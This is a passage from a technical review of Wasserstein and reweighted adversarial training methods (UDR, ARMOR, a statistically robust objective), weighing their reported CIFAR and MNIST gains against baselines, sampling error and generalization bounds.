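2. The adversary then chooses R to maximize $\mathbb{E}_R[\varphi_\lambda] - \lambda\,KL(R\|P)$. By the Donsker–Varadhan identity, the maximum is $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi_\lambda/\lambda}]$.

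The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi_\lambda(z)/\lambda}\big]\Big\},$$

and the adversary gives example i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\varphi_\lambda(z_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi_\lambda(z_j)/\lambda}}.$$

The Sinkhorn dual contains a similar log-exponential, but it averages over the perturbations of one image, whereas the one here averages over images and keeps only the worst perturbation of each. A training step is then ordinary adversarial training, with each perturbed image's gradient weighted in proportion to $w_i$.

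In the two-point example with a cap of 1, the perturbed losses are 3 and 1, and no transport adversary can raise the average above 2. If moves inside the cap are free and the KL budget is 0.33, the minimizing λ is about 1, the steep point gets 88% of the weight, and the weighted average loss rises to 2.76.

Other divergences give different weights, and the dual then has a second variable μ, as it did for the perturbations of a single image, except that here all the examples share one μ. With the α-divergences that Birrell and Ebrahimi also use, examples get no weight while their net loss is below a threshold.

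### Comparison with MART's weights

MART multiplies its KL term by $1-p_y(x)$, a factor that Wang and colleagues chose by hand. If g is the cross-entropy and the objective doesn't penalize moves inside the cap, the exponential weight is proportional to $p_y(x')^{-1/\lambda}$. For a batch of five images, where the classifier gives each image's correct class the same probability before and after perturbation, λ is about 4.2 with a KL budget of 0.1. The table scales MART's factors to sum to 100%.

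| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | MART's factor, scaled | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 36.0% | 21.8% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 39.6% | 37.7% |

MART gives almost no weight to images that the classifier gets right with confidence, and it gives nearly the same weight to an image whether the probability of its correct class is 0.1 or 0.01. Exponential weights, by contrast, are nearly equal for these easy images and keep growing as the loss grows.

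The exponential weight also multiplies the whole loss and depends on the other images in the batch, whereas MART's factor multiplies only the KL term and depends on one image. This matters for mislabelled images, because a classifier that has learned the true class gives the wrong label a low probability, and the exponential weights then push it strongly toward that label. MART's factor never exceeds 1, and the KL term doesn't contain the label.

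### Experiments with exponential weights

Birrell and Ebrahimi call their method ARMOR. For each batch, it runs a gradient attack, updates λ and, where needed, μ, then updates the classifier. The extra computation is small. ARMOR computes the weights within each batch, so it can't shift weight from an easy batch to a hard one.

They added reweighting to UDR-PGD, TRADES and MART, using a ResNet-18. For TRADES and MART, they kept the hard limit on perturbations and set the transport cost inside it to zero, so the adversary uses its whole budget for reweighting. The transport cost they attribute to UDR is zero inside the radius and grows with the square of the amount by which each pixel exceeds it. Bui and colleagues' paper gives a different formula, so this one may come from their code.

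| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% | 42.5% | 72.4% | 39.3% |
| UDR-PGD | 81.7% | 48.4% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| UDR-PGD with reweighting | 80.3% | 48.6% | 70.5% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% | 47.8% |
| TRADES with reweighting | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
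| MART | 81.9% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 44.8% |
| UDR-MART | 80.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| MART with reweighting | 81.0% | 50.6% | 65.5% | 50.2% |

The CIFAR-100 accuracies look so high because the radius is only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255 used for CIFAR-10.

The headline gains of 1.9 and 2.1 points come from comparing TRADES with reweighting to UDR-TRADES. The gains over TRADES itself, which has the same hard limit, are 2.7 and 3.2 points. But Birrell and Ebrahimi copied every baseline except UDR-PGD from the paper by Bui and colleagues, so differences in code or tuning could account for part of any gain. They ran UDR-PGD themselves, and in that comparison reweighting added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 and 3.0 points. The table has no error bars.

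The MART rows differ in more than the weights. Birrell and Ebrahimi apply the boosted cross-entropy to the perturbed image, as in the original MART, and their attack maximizes the whole MART loss. Either change could explain part of the improvement over UDR-MART.

An ablation on MNIST better isolates the effect of the weights. When Birrell and Ebrahimi gradually made the weights equal, accuracy fell markedly on both clean and attacked images. But MNIST leaves little room for improvement. At radius 0.1, PGD training already classified 97.1% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack. KL weights raised this to 97.7%, and adding clean images to the training loss raised it to 98.1%. With α-divergence weights, the corresponding figures were 97.3% and 98.1%, so most of the gain in that case came from adding clean images. The CIFAR experiments also trained on both clean and perturbed images,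 and a similar ablation there would be more informative.

### Finite samples and robust overfitting

Liu and colleagues instead use reweighting to account for sampling error. A Wasserstein adversary perturbs the training set, which is only a sample of the true distribution, and the transport budget isn't designed to cover the resulting error. Liu and colleagues connect this error with robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then declines while the training loss keeps falling. Robust overfitting is almost as severe in UDR-PGD as in PGD training.

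Their statistically robust objective minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions Q for which some intermediate distribution R satisfies

$$W_p(P,R) \le \rho \quad\text{and}\quad KL(R\,\|\,Q) \le \gamma.$$

This formulation first applies transport, with a budget ρ that accounts for attacks. It then reweights the examples, with a statistical budget γ that accounts for sampling error.

A KL budget alone would not be enough. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) explains that the KL divergence between a finite set of training points and a continuous distribution is infinite, so no KL ball around the sample contains the true distribution. The paper enlarges the ball slightly by letting the points move, as the Wasserstein step does in the objective of Liu and colleagues.

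The algorithm takes perturbed images and the λ update from UDR, then solves a small convex problem for the weights:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i \ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i \log\frac{1}{n w_i} \le \gamma,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on perturbed image i. Because the arguments of the KL divergence are in the opposite order from those in ARMOR, the solution isn't exponential. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives $w_i \propto 1/(\nu-\ell_i)$, where ν is a number above the largest loss that makes the weights use up the budget.

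In the five-image batch, γ = 0.1 gives weights of 13.0%, 13.2%, 14.5%, 19.6% and 39.6%, close to those from the exponential rule. The two rules differ more when one image is far harder than the rest. In a batch of 128 with a budget of 0.1, a single image can receive up to about 12% of the weight under this rule and about 7% under the exponential one.

The exact objective allows more than reweighting. KL(R‖Q) stays finite when Q puts mass where R has none, so the adversary can move a share $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the probability mass, or 9.5% at γ = 0.1, to the worst image and label anywhere in the data space. The training algorithm only reweights the perturbed images in the batch, so it minimizes a smaller loss than the one in the theorems.

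### Results at the best and final epochs

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with three random seeds, a radius of 8/255 and γ = 0.1. HR, the method from *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, adds statistical robustness to ordinary adversarial training. The PGD attack takes 10 steps. The AutoAttack results are evidently for the final networks.

| Training | Clean | PGD, best epoch | PGD, final epoch | AutoAttack |
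|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| UDR-PGD | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| HR | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% | 41.99% |
| Statistically robust objective | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

At the final epoch, the new objective beat PGD training by 3.4 points under PGD and 2.4 under AutoAttack. But its best epoch was about a point worse than that of PGD training, and PGD training stopped at its best epoch was 4 points more robust than the new method after 200. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100 and with a larger WRN-28-10 network. At radii of 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255, UDR-PGD always had the highest peak and the new objective the highest final accuracy. Anyone who keeps the best checkpoint, a common and cheap practice, would therefore gain nothing from the new objective under this attack. (Picking the best epoch on the test set flatters every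 method slightly.)

TRADES overfits less even without the new objective. Its accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 53.54% to 51.07% at the end of training, and adding the new objective to UDR-TRADES left the peak almost unchanged at 53.58%.

Checkpoint choice also affects how to interpret the ARMOR results. Birrell and Ebrahimi's UDR-PGD network reached 48.4% under AutoAttack, while Liu and colleagues' network, trained with the same architecture and radius, ended at 42.8%. That difference is larger than any gain from reweighting on CIFAR-10 in either paper.

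The new objective compares well with training at a larger radius. PGD training at 12/255 ended with 44.48% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, similar to the new objective trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 79.55%, compared with 83.34% for the new objective. A larger γ reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy, to 80.4% at γ = 0.2. An epoch with the new objective took 13% longer than with PGD training, almost entirely because of the UDR attack.

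### Generalization guarantees

A generalization guarantee relates the robust loss on the training set to the loss on the distribution it came from. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* covers general transport costs without reweighting. With reweighting, the theorem of Liu and colleagues states that the true loss is at most the statistically robust training loss, for all parameters θ at once, with probability at least

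$$1 - e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}, \qquad \delta = \Big(\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{diam}+1}\Big)^p.$$

Here diam is the largest distance between two data points, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the data space. A second theorem bounds the adversarial test loss at radius ε in the same way if training uses a transport budget somewhat above ε. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and neither theorem requires a limit on how fast the loss can change.

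For images, however, the bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so γn is 5,000 at γ = 0.1. With p = 1, ρ = 8/255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, δ is 4/255 even if one ignores the cost of changing labels. The probability is then positive only if about 900 balls cover the data space, so every possible image must be within 4 intensity levels of one of 900 reference images at every pixel. Liu and colleagues reply that CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but covering a 26-dimensional cube with such balls would still take about 10³⁹.

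The proof also requires a finite distance between any two data points, so that the transport step can spread the sample out. This rules out the capped cost and the triples behind TRADES and MART, which contain copies that can't move. Of the three losses, the theorem applies only to the cross-entropy of PGD training.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove a different kind of result in a paper from March 2026. They show that the lowest achievable robust loss on the training set converges to the lowest achievable robust loss on the true distribution. For transport without reweighting, they assume that:

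- the loss always lies between 0 and some number B;
- the loss changes with the image at a limited rate, which is the same for all parameters and labels;
- finitely many parameter settings approximate the whole family of losses to any given accuracy;
- the transport cost is bounded wherever it is finite, and meets a mild growth condition.

The hard limit of PGD training satisfies the condition on the cost, and so does the smoothed cost of Bui and colleagues if pixel values are bounded. Birrell and Shen treat the fixed copy of each image as part of its label, so the theorem covers the Wasserstein versions of all three losses.

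The two robust losses then differ by more than $2D_n + t$ in either direction with probability at most $e^{-2t^2n/B^2}$, and $D_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A companion theorem shows that a classifier that nearly minimizes the robust loss on the training set also nearly minimizes it on the true distribution. The bounds don't depend on the transport budget. Some earlier bounds grow as the budget shrinks, and others don't approach zero with more data when the budget is fixed.

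Deep networks with bounded weights and inputs can meet these assumptions, but the numbers are again far out of reach. For k parameters in a ball of radius 1 and a hard limit,

$$D_n \le 24\sqrt{\frac{2LBk}{n}},$$

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Even if L were no larger than B, $2D_n$ would fall below B, the whole range of the loss, only with more than 50 billion training images. The theorems also concern the exact worst case, which PGD can only approximate from below.

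With reweighting, the rate becomes $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for KL and α-divergences, under suitable conditions on the cost. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many labels and that the transport cost is finite for every change that keeps the label, which excludes the hard limit. TRADES, MART and the UDR-PGD loss with its clean term have infinitely many possible labels, because each label includes a copy of the image. The reweighted versions of TRADES and MART, which had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the experiments of Birrell and Ebrahimi, violate both assumptions. The theorem does cover reweighted PGD training with a soft limit and no clean term, but it doesn't imply that reweighting narrows the gap between training and test robustness.

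## Whether the measured gains come from the Wasserstein formulation

UDR improved accuracy by 0.5 to 3.7 points in all twelve AutoAttack comparisons that Bui and colleagues report. The gains were below 1 point against the best-tuned baselines. They report no repeated training runs, and their controls don't separate the effect of the Wasserstein objective from that of the softer projection that comes with it. UDR's largest gains, on MNIST, were measured with a PGD attack that overstates robustness.

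### Results with ResNet-18

The main experiments used a ResNet-18, with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. A 200-step PGD attack ran on all 10,000 test images, while AutoAttack and the B&B attack ran on 1,000 test images. B&B starts from an adversarial example and follows the decision boundary toward the original image. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard method, then of its UDR version.

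| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | B&B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 86.4 → 86.4 | 46.0 → 48.9 | 42.5 → 44.8 | 44.2 → 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8 → 84.4 | 51.9 → 53.6 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 50.2 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 81.9 → 80.1 | 53.3 → 54.1 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 49.3 → 50.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 72.4 → 73.5 | 41.7 → 45.1 | 39.3 → 41.9 | 39.6 → 42.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 68.1 → 69.6 | 49.7 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 | 47.2 → 48.7 |
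| CIFAR-100, MART | 68.1 → 67.5 | 49.8 → 52.0 | 44.8 → 48.5 | 45.4 → 48.6 |

In their text, Bui and colleagues report that UDR-PGD's improvement is over 3% against every attack on both datasets. In their table, only one of the six gains is that large, and the others range from 1.8 to 2.9 points.

The most surprising result is that UDR-TRADES has 3.6 points higher clean accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10, since training on larger perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy. With a larger network, UDR-TRADES had slightly lower clean accuracy than TRADES, so the gain on ResNet-18 may be due to a weak TRADES baseline.

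The CIFAR-100 gains depend on the training radius. When Bui and colleagues trained with the usual 8/255 instead of 0.01, UDR-PGD still gained 3.7 points under PGD at that radius (22.8% to 26.5%), but UDR-TRADES gained 0.5 points and UDR-MART 0.3. UDR-MART had gained 2.2 points at the smaller radius. Bui and colleagues suggest that MART is sensitive to the training radius, since its clean accuracy fell below that of TRADES.

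### Sampling error and single runs

If a network classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For accuracies between 40% and 50% on 1,000 images, this is about 1.6 percentage points.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose exactly one of the two networks is right on a share d of the images. The standard error of the gain Δ is then

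$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

If d is 10%, the standard error is 1.0 point, and UDR-PGD's AutoAttack gain of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 is more than two standard errors. The gains of 0.8 points for TRADES and 0.9 for MART amount to eight and nine images out of 1,000. These gains would reach two standard errors only if d were about 2% or less, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks.

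PGD is the weaker attack, but its results are more precise because they use ten times as many images. With d at 10%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so the PGD gains of 2.9, 1.7 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 are probably not due to chance in the choice of test images.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test images. Retraining a network with a different random seed also changes its accuracy, and using a larger test set wouldn't measure that change. Bui and colleagues report one figure per method, without error bars. They also don't describe a validation set, so they may have chosen τ on the test images, which would slightly favour UDR.

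### Results with WideResNet

The better evidence comes from a WRN-34-10 that Bui and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated with AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. For this network, they removed the clean loss term from PGD training and used a published set of training settings.

| Method | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93 → 84.60 | 55.04 → 55.71 | 52.12 → 52.98 |
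| TRADES | 85.70 → 84.93 | 56.97 → 57.35 | 53.82 → 54.45 |
| PGD training with AWP | 85.57 → 85.51 | 57.78 → 58.65 | 53.91 → 54.40 |

The AutoAttack gains are 0.86, 0.63 and 0.49 points. If each pair of networks disagrees on 10% of the images, these are about 2.7, 2.0 and 1.6 standard errors. The three comparisons share the same test images and much of the same code, so they are not independent confirmations.

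Bui and colleagues conclude that UDR-TRADES and UDR with AWP are more robust than recent RobustBench entries with the same architecture and no extra data. The best of the four entries they list has 53.51% robust accuracy. They acknowledge in a footnote that RobustBench gives 56.17% for a combination of AWP and TRADES, but say there, without giving a reason, that this figure "might not be used as a reference". It is 1.7 points above their best result, so their conclusion holds only if that combination is excluded.

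The 56.17% figure isn't direct evidence against UDR, because Bui and colleagues combined AWP with PGD training, not with TRADES. They don't report results for UDR added to AWP and TRADES together, the combination that already had the highest accuracy, so it is unclear whether UDR would help there.

### Transferred attacks and the C&W attack

Bui and colleagues also generated PGD examples on one network and tested them on another. On average, UDR-PGD was 2.0 points more accurate than PGD training, UDR-TRADES 1.8 points more accurate than TRADES, and UDR-MART 1.0 point more accurate than MART. A transferred attack doesn't use the gradients of the network being tested, so the CIFAR-10 gains are less likely to come from that network hiding useful gradients from the attacker. However, transferred attacks are weak. They left UDR-PGD with about 64% accuracy, compared with 44.8% under AutoAttack.

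UDR's advantage looks much larger under the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. It minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big\{0,\; z_y(x') - \max_{k\ne y} z_k(x')\big\},$$

where c sets the weight on causing an error. On the WRN-34-10, accuracies were as follows.

| Method | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 40.85 → 47.31 | 25.90 → 31.58 | 12.95 → 16.57 |
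| TRADES | 47.65 → 49.14 | 34.30 → 36.33 | 21.03 → 23.28 |
| PGD training with AWP | 49.91 → 54.44 | 34.31 → 39.86 | 18.97 → 23.61 |

The average gains are 5.3, 1.9 and 4.9 points, and Bui and colleagues say the result strongly emphasizes the contribution of distributional robustness. But accuracy at a fixed c depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 0.9 changes no predictions, yet the attack then behaves as if c were 10% lower and succeeds less often. Accuracy falls so steeply as c increases that shrinking the logits of the PGD-trained network by roughly 10% to 14% would reproduce all three UDR-PGD results.

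UDR may well have made the logits smaller, since training on larger perturbations tends to make a network less confident. A fairer test would search over c for each image and compare the smallest successful perturbations. Under AutoAttack, whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, UDR-PGD's advantage was only 0.86 points.

### How much training settings matter

For the larger network, Bui and colleagues adopted the settings published in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). That paper compared the settings used by 21 earlier adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found little consistency. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

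They then varied one setting at a time, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD.

| Change | Network and method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10, PGD training | 46.43 → 52.19 |
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 51.54 → 53.80 |
| Adam optimizer instead of SGD | ResNet-18, PGD training | 48.51 → 44.04 |
| Ending the training attack early | ResNet-18, PGD training | 48.51 → 46.04 |
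| Label smoothing of 0.3 | ResNet-18, PGD training | 48.51 → 49.24 |
| Different batch normalization mode during the attack | ResNet-18, PGD training | 48.51 → 48.75 |

Changing the weight decay alone moved robust accuracy by almost 6 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2, so a researcher who checked only clean accuracy would miss the problem. Lower weight decay made the network overfit sooner, but cutting the learning rate before overfitting began didn't close the gap. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a similar sensitivity for another architecture. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.69% with a weight decay of 0.0004, 54.14% with 0.0005 and 49.69% again with 0.0007.

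Pang and colleagues note that in earlier benchmarks, stopping PGD training early matched the gains from almost all the improvements proposed until then, including TRADES. They then retrained TRADES networks with little more than a change of weight decay and set a new record on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

One of those networks had 54.64% accuracy, slightly above UDR-TRADES at 54.45%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pang and colleagues used a radius of 0.031 for that network, slightly smaller than 8/255 (about 0.0314). Judging by how quickly TRADES loses accuracy as the attack grows, the smaller test radius alone raises accuracy by about 0.4 points. With a radius of 8/255, their best WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES had 53.88% accuracy, close to the 53.82% of the baseline that Bui and colleagues trained. UDR-TRADES therefore leads two separately trained baselines by about 0.6 points.

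On ResNet-18, the PGD baseline of Bui and colleagues reached only 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas PGD training reached 48.51% in the experiments of Pang and colleagues. UDR-PGD reached 44.8%, so ordinary PGD training with good settings was 3.7 points more robust than UDR-PGD, although its clean accuracy was 3.9 points lower.

Part of this difference comes from the clean loss term, which shifts training toward clean accuracy. Bui and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.0035, seven times the recommended value, but this probably matters less than it would at the same learning rate, because they used 0.01 instead of 0.1. Each SGD update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate, which is 0.000035 in their setup and 0.00005 in that of Pang and colleagues.

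Overfitting may explain more of the measured gains. Bui and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, last cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and don't mention early stopping in the ResNet-18 experiments.

UDR and its baseline used the same poor settings, so the settings alone don't explain why UDR did better. But a gain over an overfitted network can shrink when the baseline improves. UDR-PGD's advantage under AutoAttack was 2.3 points on the ResNet-18 but 0.86 on the WRN-34-10, where the baseline's 52.12% nearly matched the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues got from their best checkpoint. The architecture and the loss also changed, so the settings may not be the only reason the advantage was smaller.

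### Independent runs of UDR-PGD

Two other groups have trained UDR-PGD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. One of them, Liu and colleagues, also trained the baseline and used three seeds. UDR-PGD beat PGD training by 1.4 points under PGD attack at the final epoch, but by only 0.3 points when each method stopped at its best epoch. So UDR seems to reduce robust overfitting slightly, and early stopping removes most of the benefit.

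Birrell and Ebrahimi didn't run their own PGD baseline, but their UDR-PGD network had 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 48.5% that Pang and colleagues got with ordinary PGD training. The UDR-PGD network of Liu and colleagues had only 42.8%. The two UDR-PGD results differ by 5.6 points, more than twice the gain that Bui and colleagues measured, so comparisons between papers can't establish a gain that small.

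### PGD training with a larger radius

By the end of training, UDR's perturbations averaged 0.034 in ℓ∞ size instead of 0.031, so the simplest explanation for its gain is the larger radius. Bui and colleagues tested this by running PGD training with hard limits of 0.034 and 0.037. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD attacks of increasing size.

| Attack radius | PGD training, 0.031 | PGD training, 0.034 | PGD training, 0.037 | UDR-PGD |
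|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 48.9 |
| 10/255 | 33.7 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 36.4 |
| 12/255 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 26.3 |
| 14/255 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| 16/255 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 20/255 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Average gain | – | 0.75 | −0.07 | 3.08 |

The paper's best control is a slightly larger hard limit on the perturbation. A limit of 0.034 should produce nearly the same final perturbations as UDR, with most pixels at or near the edge, but it gave only about a quarter of UDR's average gain. A limit of 0.037 gave no gain. If these single runs are typical, the larger radius explains only a small part of UDR's gain.

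Bui and colleagues' larger-radius controls may not be typical. Accuracy at 8/255 rose by 0.7 points when the training radius went from 0.031 to 0.034, then fell by 1.8 points at 0.037. A reversal over such a small range looks like variation between runs. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the training radius to 12/255 added almost 3 points under AutoAttack at 8/255 but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Bui and colleagues don't report clean accuracy or AutoAttack results for their controls, so we can't tell how they compare with UDR on either measure.

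They also tried a fixed radius of 16/255, and radii that increased from 8/255 to 16/255 or decreased from 16/255 to 8/255 between epochs 20 and 70. In their plots, none beat UDR-PGD. These results rule out some crude alternatives, but the radii reach far beyond UDR's final perturbation size of about 8.7/255. A closer imitation would start at 8/255 and rise slowly to 8.7/255.

The controls all keep the hard projection, and UDR replaces it with a pull toward the original image. Several simple variants could show which part of the change matters:

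- the same attack with λ fixed at a moderate value, which keeps the soft pull but doesn't learn λ;
- the same attack with λ on a preset schedule that copies the values from a UDR run, which removes any response to the current batch;
- steps with no pull and no projection, but fewer or smaller so that perturbations stay about as large as UDR's;
- a hard projection only after the last step, so that the search itself can leave the ball.

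None of these needs a transport budget. The last two would test Bui and colleagues' explanation that the attack finds better local maxima when a hard limit doesn't restrict it. If that is right, a better search within the ordinary pointwise problem might work equally well.

The fixed-λ experiments don't show whether the gains come from the Wasserstein formulation. They used the method of Sinha and colleagues, without a larger penalty for moving points outside the radius, and the most robust settings lost much more clean accuracy.

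### The MNIST result at radius 0.4

The largest gains in the paper are on MNIST, with a training radius of 0.3 and PGD attacks at radii up to 0.425. Each cell again gives the accuracy of the standard method, then of its UDR version.

| Attack radius | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0 → 94.3 | 95.5 → 96.9 | 94.7 → 96.0 |
| 0.325 | 67.8 → 92.9 | 85.2 → 96.9 | 66.1 → 95.0 |
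| 0.35 | 21.1 → 90.1 | 34.4 → 95.8 | 9.4 → 94.1 |
| 0.375 | 6.8 → 79.2 | 5.8 → 95.1 | 0.9 → 92.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 → 22.3 | 0.6 → 94.5 | 0.2 → 88.8 |
| 0.425 | 1.2 → 3.8 | 0.1 → 88.5 | 0.1 → 37.7 |

At radius 0.4, TRADES classifies 0.6% of the images correctly and UDR-TRADES 94.5%. According to Bui and colleagues, results like this clearly demonstrate that UDR generalizes better to stronger attacks.

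The 94.5% at radius 0.4 is too high, because in the paper's own results AutoAttack lowered UDR-TRADES to 92.2% at radius 0.3. Every perturbation allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.4, so accuracy at 0.4 can't be higher than at 0.3. PGD therefore overstates accuracy at 0.4 by at least about 2 points, and possibly by far more. AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images, which adds a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard TRADES network also lost about 4 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD at radius 0.3, so this weakness of PGD isn't specific to UDR.

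Gradient masking could hide the remaining adversarial examples. A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist near an image but the loss there is almost flat or its gradient points in an unhelpful direction. PGD then barely moves or moves in the wrong direction, so it can miss them. MNIST makes masking easy because most pixels are almost black or almost white. A network can learn to treat values below 0.5 as black and values above it as white, so that small changes to a pixel have almost no effect on the loss.

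The same thresholding can also make a network truly robust. At radius 0.4, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so neither crosses 0.5. High accuracy at this radius is therefore possible, and PGD alone can't distinguish real robustness from masked gradients.

If the robustness is real, larger training perturbations are the likely cause. For MNIST, the UDR attack starts each pixel at a random displacement of up to 0.3 and takes 40 steps of 0.01. Without a projection, a pixel can move up to 0.7 from its original value. The ℓ∞ pull corrects only one pixel per step, so it affects at most 40 of the 784 pixels, however large λ is. As printed, the algorithm could easily train on perturbations of 0.4 or more.

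TRADES with a hard radius of 0.4 would then be the proper baseline, but the larger-radius controls were run only on CIFAR-10. Without that baseline, the gap at 0.4 may only show that a network trained on large perturbations resists them better than one trained on smaller ones.

To test for masked gradients, one could run AutoAttack at radius 0.4, including the gradient-free Square Attack, and PGD at radius 0.5. At radius 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed about 11% accuracy, the share of images showing the most common digit. If accuracy under PGD stayed much higher than that, PGD would be failing to find perturbations that exist.

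### What the leading models use

Much of the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 models comes from larger networks and more training data. *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the RobustBench table from around 2024. The table's top two models, both from 2023, have AutoAttack accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. Both use very large networks and 50 million synthetic images, and according to their titles, the two papers' gains come from architectural design principles and better diffusion models. In 2026, Bunzel reported that the best model had reached 75.28%.

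Those models score 16 to 21 points higher than UDR-TRADES, but the gap is weak evidence about the loss, because Bui and colleagues used no extra data and smaller networks. It is unclear whether UDR would still help at that scale. If UDR helps mainly by reducing overfitting, training on 50 million additional images would probably remove most of its benefit.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Bai and colleagues saw smaller improvements on models pretrained with huge synthetic datasets. They also wrote down an objective with separately weighted pointwise and average-limit TRADES terms, which could help separate the two kinds of robustness. Setting the average-limit weight to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would give the missing control. They left this for future work because of the computation it needs.

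### A real gain or a reinterpretation

The main evidence for a real gain is its consistency. UDR scored higher in all twelve AutoAttack comparisons, across three datasets, three architectures and four kinds of training. It also did better against transferred attacks. On the WRN-34-10, it beat well-tuned baselines on the full test set, and Liu and colleagues also found a gain in their own runs. A larger hard radius didn't reproduce the gain. UDR plausibly adds about half a point to one point on a well-tuned network.

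The Wasserstein formulation may only reinterpret adversarial training, without causing UDR's measured gains. Theorem 1 doesn't predict any improvement. The new feature that should matter is a budget shared between images, but UDR's attack moves nearly all CIFAR-10 images by similar amounts, so it hardly uses the sharing. The rest of the method is PGD with a softer boundary, which someone could have proposed without optimal transport.

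The evidence supports the second case's explanation of the cause, but a small gain is still possible. The Wasserstein formulation may have led Bui and colleagues to a useful change in the attack, but no experiment so far shows that the shared budget produces the improvement.

A small experiment could settle whether the gains come from the Wasserstein formulation. It would train ordinary TRADES, UDR-TRADES and a version of UDR-TRADES with a fixed λ under the same settings, choose checkpoints on held-out images, and test all of them with AutoAttack on the full test set. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, four training runs per method would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.6 points. If the fixed-λ version matched UDR-TRADES, the soft boundary would be enough to explain the gain. If UDR-TRADES did better, a further run with a preset λ schedule would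 show whether λ's response to the batch average matters.
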